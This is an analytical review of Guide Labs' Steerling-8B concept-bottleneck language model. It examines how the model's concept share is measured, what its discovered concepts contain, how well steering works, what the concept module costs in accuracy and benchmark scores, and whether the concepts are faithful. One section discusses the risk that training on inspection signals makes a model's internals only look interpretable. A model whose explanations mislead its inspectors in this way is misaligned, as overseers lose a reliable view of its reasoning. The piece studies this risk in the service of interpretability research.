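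### How much the leftover carries

Guide Labs measures the share of a score that comes from concepts as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

In the example with "investing", the share is (1.8 + 0.7) / 5 = 50%. For Steerling, the share averages 87.6% after the second stage of training, so the leftover accounts for about 12.4%.

That figure combines the known and discovered concepts. A model that got 5% from known concepts and 83% from discovered ones would score about the same as a model with the opposite split, but the known concepts would explain far less of its output. Comparing these results with earlier hybrid models would require a separate figure for the known concepts.

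The formula can also exaggerate the role of concepts, because it adds up absolute values. If the known term adds 10 to a score, the discovered term subtracts 10 and the leftover adds 2, the concept share is 20/22, or 91%, even though the two concept terms cancel and the leftover supplies the whole score of 2. Because the model chooses tokens by comparing their scores, a discovered term that raised every token's score by 10 would also increase the concept share without changing any choice.

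Removing the leftover is a more direct test, and Guide Labs did this in two ways. One was to train another version of the smaller model without a leftover from the start, as the technical report describes. Its loss was higher throughout. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a leftover. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the leftover eliminated almost half of the model's gain over guessing. Guide Labs kept the leftover for this reason. Without the leftover, the concept share is 100% simply because the sum contains only concepts.

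In the other test, described in the release announcement, Guide Labs removed the leftover from the finished 8-billion-parameter model. The company reports only a small effect on several standard benchmarks and concludes that the model's predictions mostly go through concepts. The two results are compatible because a model may need the leftover to learn well but hardly need it afterwards to answer multiple-choice questions, where small errors in the scores often do not change the chosen answer. The leftover may matter more when the model writes freely and has to choose among about 100,000 tokens at every position.

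The discovered concepts would remain in place even if this test succeeded completely. Measuring reliance on the free part as Debot and Marra define it would require switching off both û and ε and counting how often the predicted token stays the same.

### What the discovered concepts contain

The discovered concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs multiplies a concept's vector by the weights of the final layer to find the tokens it promotes most, then looks for a common theme among them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. Many of these concepts concern the form of a text, and a library made up mostly of topics would tend to miss them.

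The discovered concepts are less coherent than the known ones on a score that Guide Labs calculates from the model's vectors. Most of the known concepts score around 0.35 to 0.45 and most of the discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, although the two groups overlap. A language model that read each concept's name and top tokens rated both groups about equally clear, at 7 to 8 out of 10. But a name based on the tokens a concept promotes describes only its effect on the output, so a reader could not tell from the name alone which texts activate the concept.

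The discovered concepts are also less separate from one another than their number suggests. To save memory, Guide Labs builds their vectors as the product of two smaller tables:

U = AB,

where B has only 256 rows. Every discovered vector is therefore a mixture of the same 256 vectors, and û can vary in at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of h. Anything outside those dimensions has to come from the known concepts or the leftover. In the smaller model, this saving reduced the concept share from about 90% to 80%, and Guide Labs agrees that it makes the model rely more on the leftover. It may also help to explain why training without a leftover did so much damage.

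### Steering the text

In a CBM, an expert corrects a concept that the model has predicted wrongly. Steering is meant to make a model write about a chosen concept, so there is no true value to enter. Steerling adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position, at an intermediate layer and again at each later one. Because the change then passes through further nonlinear layers, the exact formula for the score cannot predict its full effect.

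Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts for each. A judge scored how clearly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report adds a comparison with a much simpler method, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The judge scored texts for 72 concepts from 0 to 2, where a concept score of 1 means the concept is present but weak. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

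| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. Even after the second stage, steering's harmonic mean was slightly lower than what prompting had achieved with the earlier model. Although training used four losses designed to give the concepts meaning, about a third of the concepts were unusable as controls after the main run because they failed to activate however strongly Guide Labs injected them. Less common concepts failed most often.

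Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered an injected concept. The second stage therefore includes four short practice phases with two additional losses. One rewards the concept's unit for responding to its own vector, and the other rewards the model for giving more probability to the words with the highest lift for that concept. In a shorter trial run, these phases raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139. Results on other benchmarks barely changed. Because training now directly rewards the model's response to injected concepts, successful steering is weak evidence that the same concepts drive its ordinary writing.

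Suppressing a concept is harder than adding one because its vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept's contribution, the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell as intended, but those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. The released method subtracts only the positive contributions. It works partly like a list of discouraged words, so a text could still express the concept in words the vector does not promote.

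### The cost in accuracy

To estimate what the concept module costs, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: ordinary left-to-right models and models that fill in masked blocks, each with and without concepts. For every family it estimated how the lowest achievable loss falls as the training compute C grows, using

loss = a·C^α.

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
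| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked blocks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The company concludes that concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed at every scale. A fixed gap would mean nearly equal values of α, but the estimates differ by more than their margins of error. According to these values, ten times more compute lowers the loss of a masked-block model by about 11% without concepts and 15% with them, so the gap shrinks. Guide Labs convincingly attributes this to the concept library, which has the same size in every model and therefore takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. This handicaps the small models and makes the concept families appear to improve faster. For the same reason, the estimates cannot show what gap remains in large models.

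The experiments also cover a limited range of compute. Guide Labs describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but the planned budgets for the smaller models with concepts differ by a factor of only 31, and those for the smaller models without concepts by a factor of 17. Steerling used about 760 times as much compute as the largest model without concepts. Directly measuring the module's effect at Steerling's size would require an otherwise identical model without the module.

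Guide Labs extrapolated from the small models with concepts to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted. The concept share was 87.6% rather than the predicted 91.9%, so the leftover carries about 50% more than expected. The independence loss was better than predicted. Guide Labs reports that all four of its interpretability measures improve with compute. Results from the small models support this, although the fitted curves explain only 50% to 73% of the variation between those models.

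Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used about 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%. Steerling's average is about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the company's estimate of 10%. It scores higher than two of the six, LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Steerling scores 44.4% and the other two score 13.1% and 17.4%. On the remaining six benchmarks, Steerling averages 52.9%, compared with 54.0% and 54.6%. Steerling scored only 14.0% on GSM8K before the second stage, which added a lot of mathematical text.

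None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Guide Labs found that Steerling's main training run masked too much of the text in its later stages, which lowered scores on knowledge tests, and that the data contained too little mathematics and code. These choices may explain some of the gap between Steerling and other models.

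### Whether the concepts only look interpretable

A forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model's activations to match labelled concepts. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training could make the activations look right without giving them any causal effect on the model's decisions. The post reports no tests and asks specialists for their views.

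The technical report's answer to this kind of objection is based on the linear path from concepts to scores. The concepts are part of the calculation that produces each token, unlike a probe fitted to a finished model. Reducing the strength of concept i by 0.5, with everything else fixed, changes the score of token y by exactly −0.5·Kᵢ·W_y, which can be calculated in advance.

This only partly answers the objection. The formula correctly predicts the effect of such an edit, but it would for any vector, including the arbitrary one in the example above. When nobody edits the model, the leftover compensates for any errors in the concepts. The linear path therefore does not show that Steerling relied on "investing" when it wrote "stock". The small effect of removing the leftover is better evidence that the concepts matter, though it does not separate the effect of the labelled concepts from that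 of the discovered ones.

The formula also doesn't show whether a unit's name accurately describes what it represents. Guide Labs itself makes this distinction, giving the example of a "sports" unit that also carries hidden information about gender. The formula would correctly calculate the effect of changing that unit even though its name is incomplete.

Evidence about meaning has to come from other measures, and the concept loss is a poor one. Almost every concept is absent from almost every passage, so even a predictor that ignores the text can have a low loss. Steerling's loss is 0.002. In a test of the Atlas annotator, passages had about eight labels each. If the passages used to test Steerling are similar, and the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, giving every concept the same small probability would produce a loss of about 0.0023.

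Guide Labs reports a ranking score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which shows that the units respond to the text. But with eight labels per passage, an average concept applies to only one passage in about 4,100. At that score, the passage that has the concept would still rank below about 150 of the others on average. This may be good enough to find examples of a concept, but it's weak evidence that any single detection is correct. The labels come from the Atlas annotator, so some apparent errors may be correct detections of concepts that the annotator missed.

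Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can test the known concepts separately. They could adapt the random-concept test of Zabounidis and colleagues. They would replace the known term with the one from an unrelated passage, keep the discovered term and the leftover fixed, and count how often the predicted token changes.
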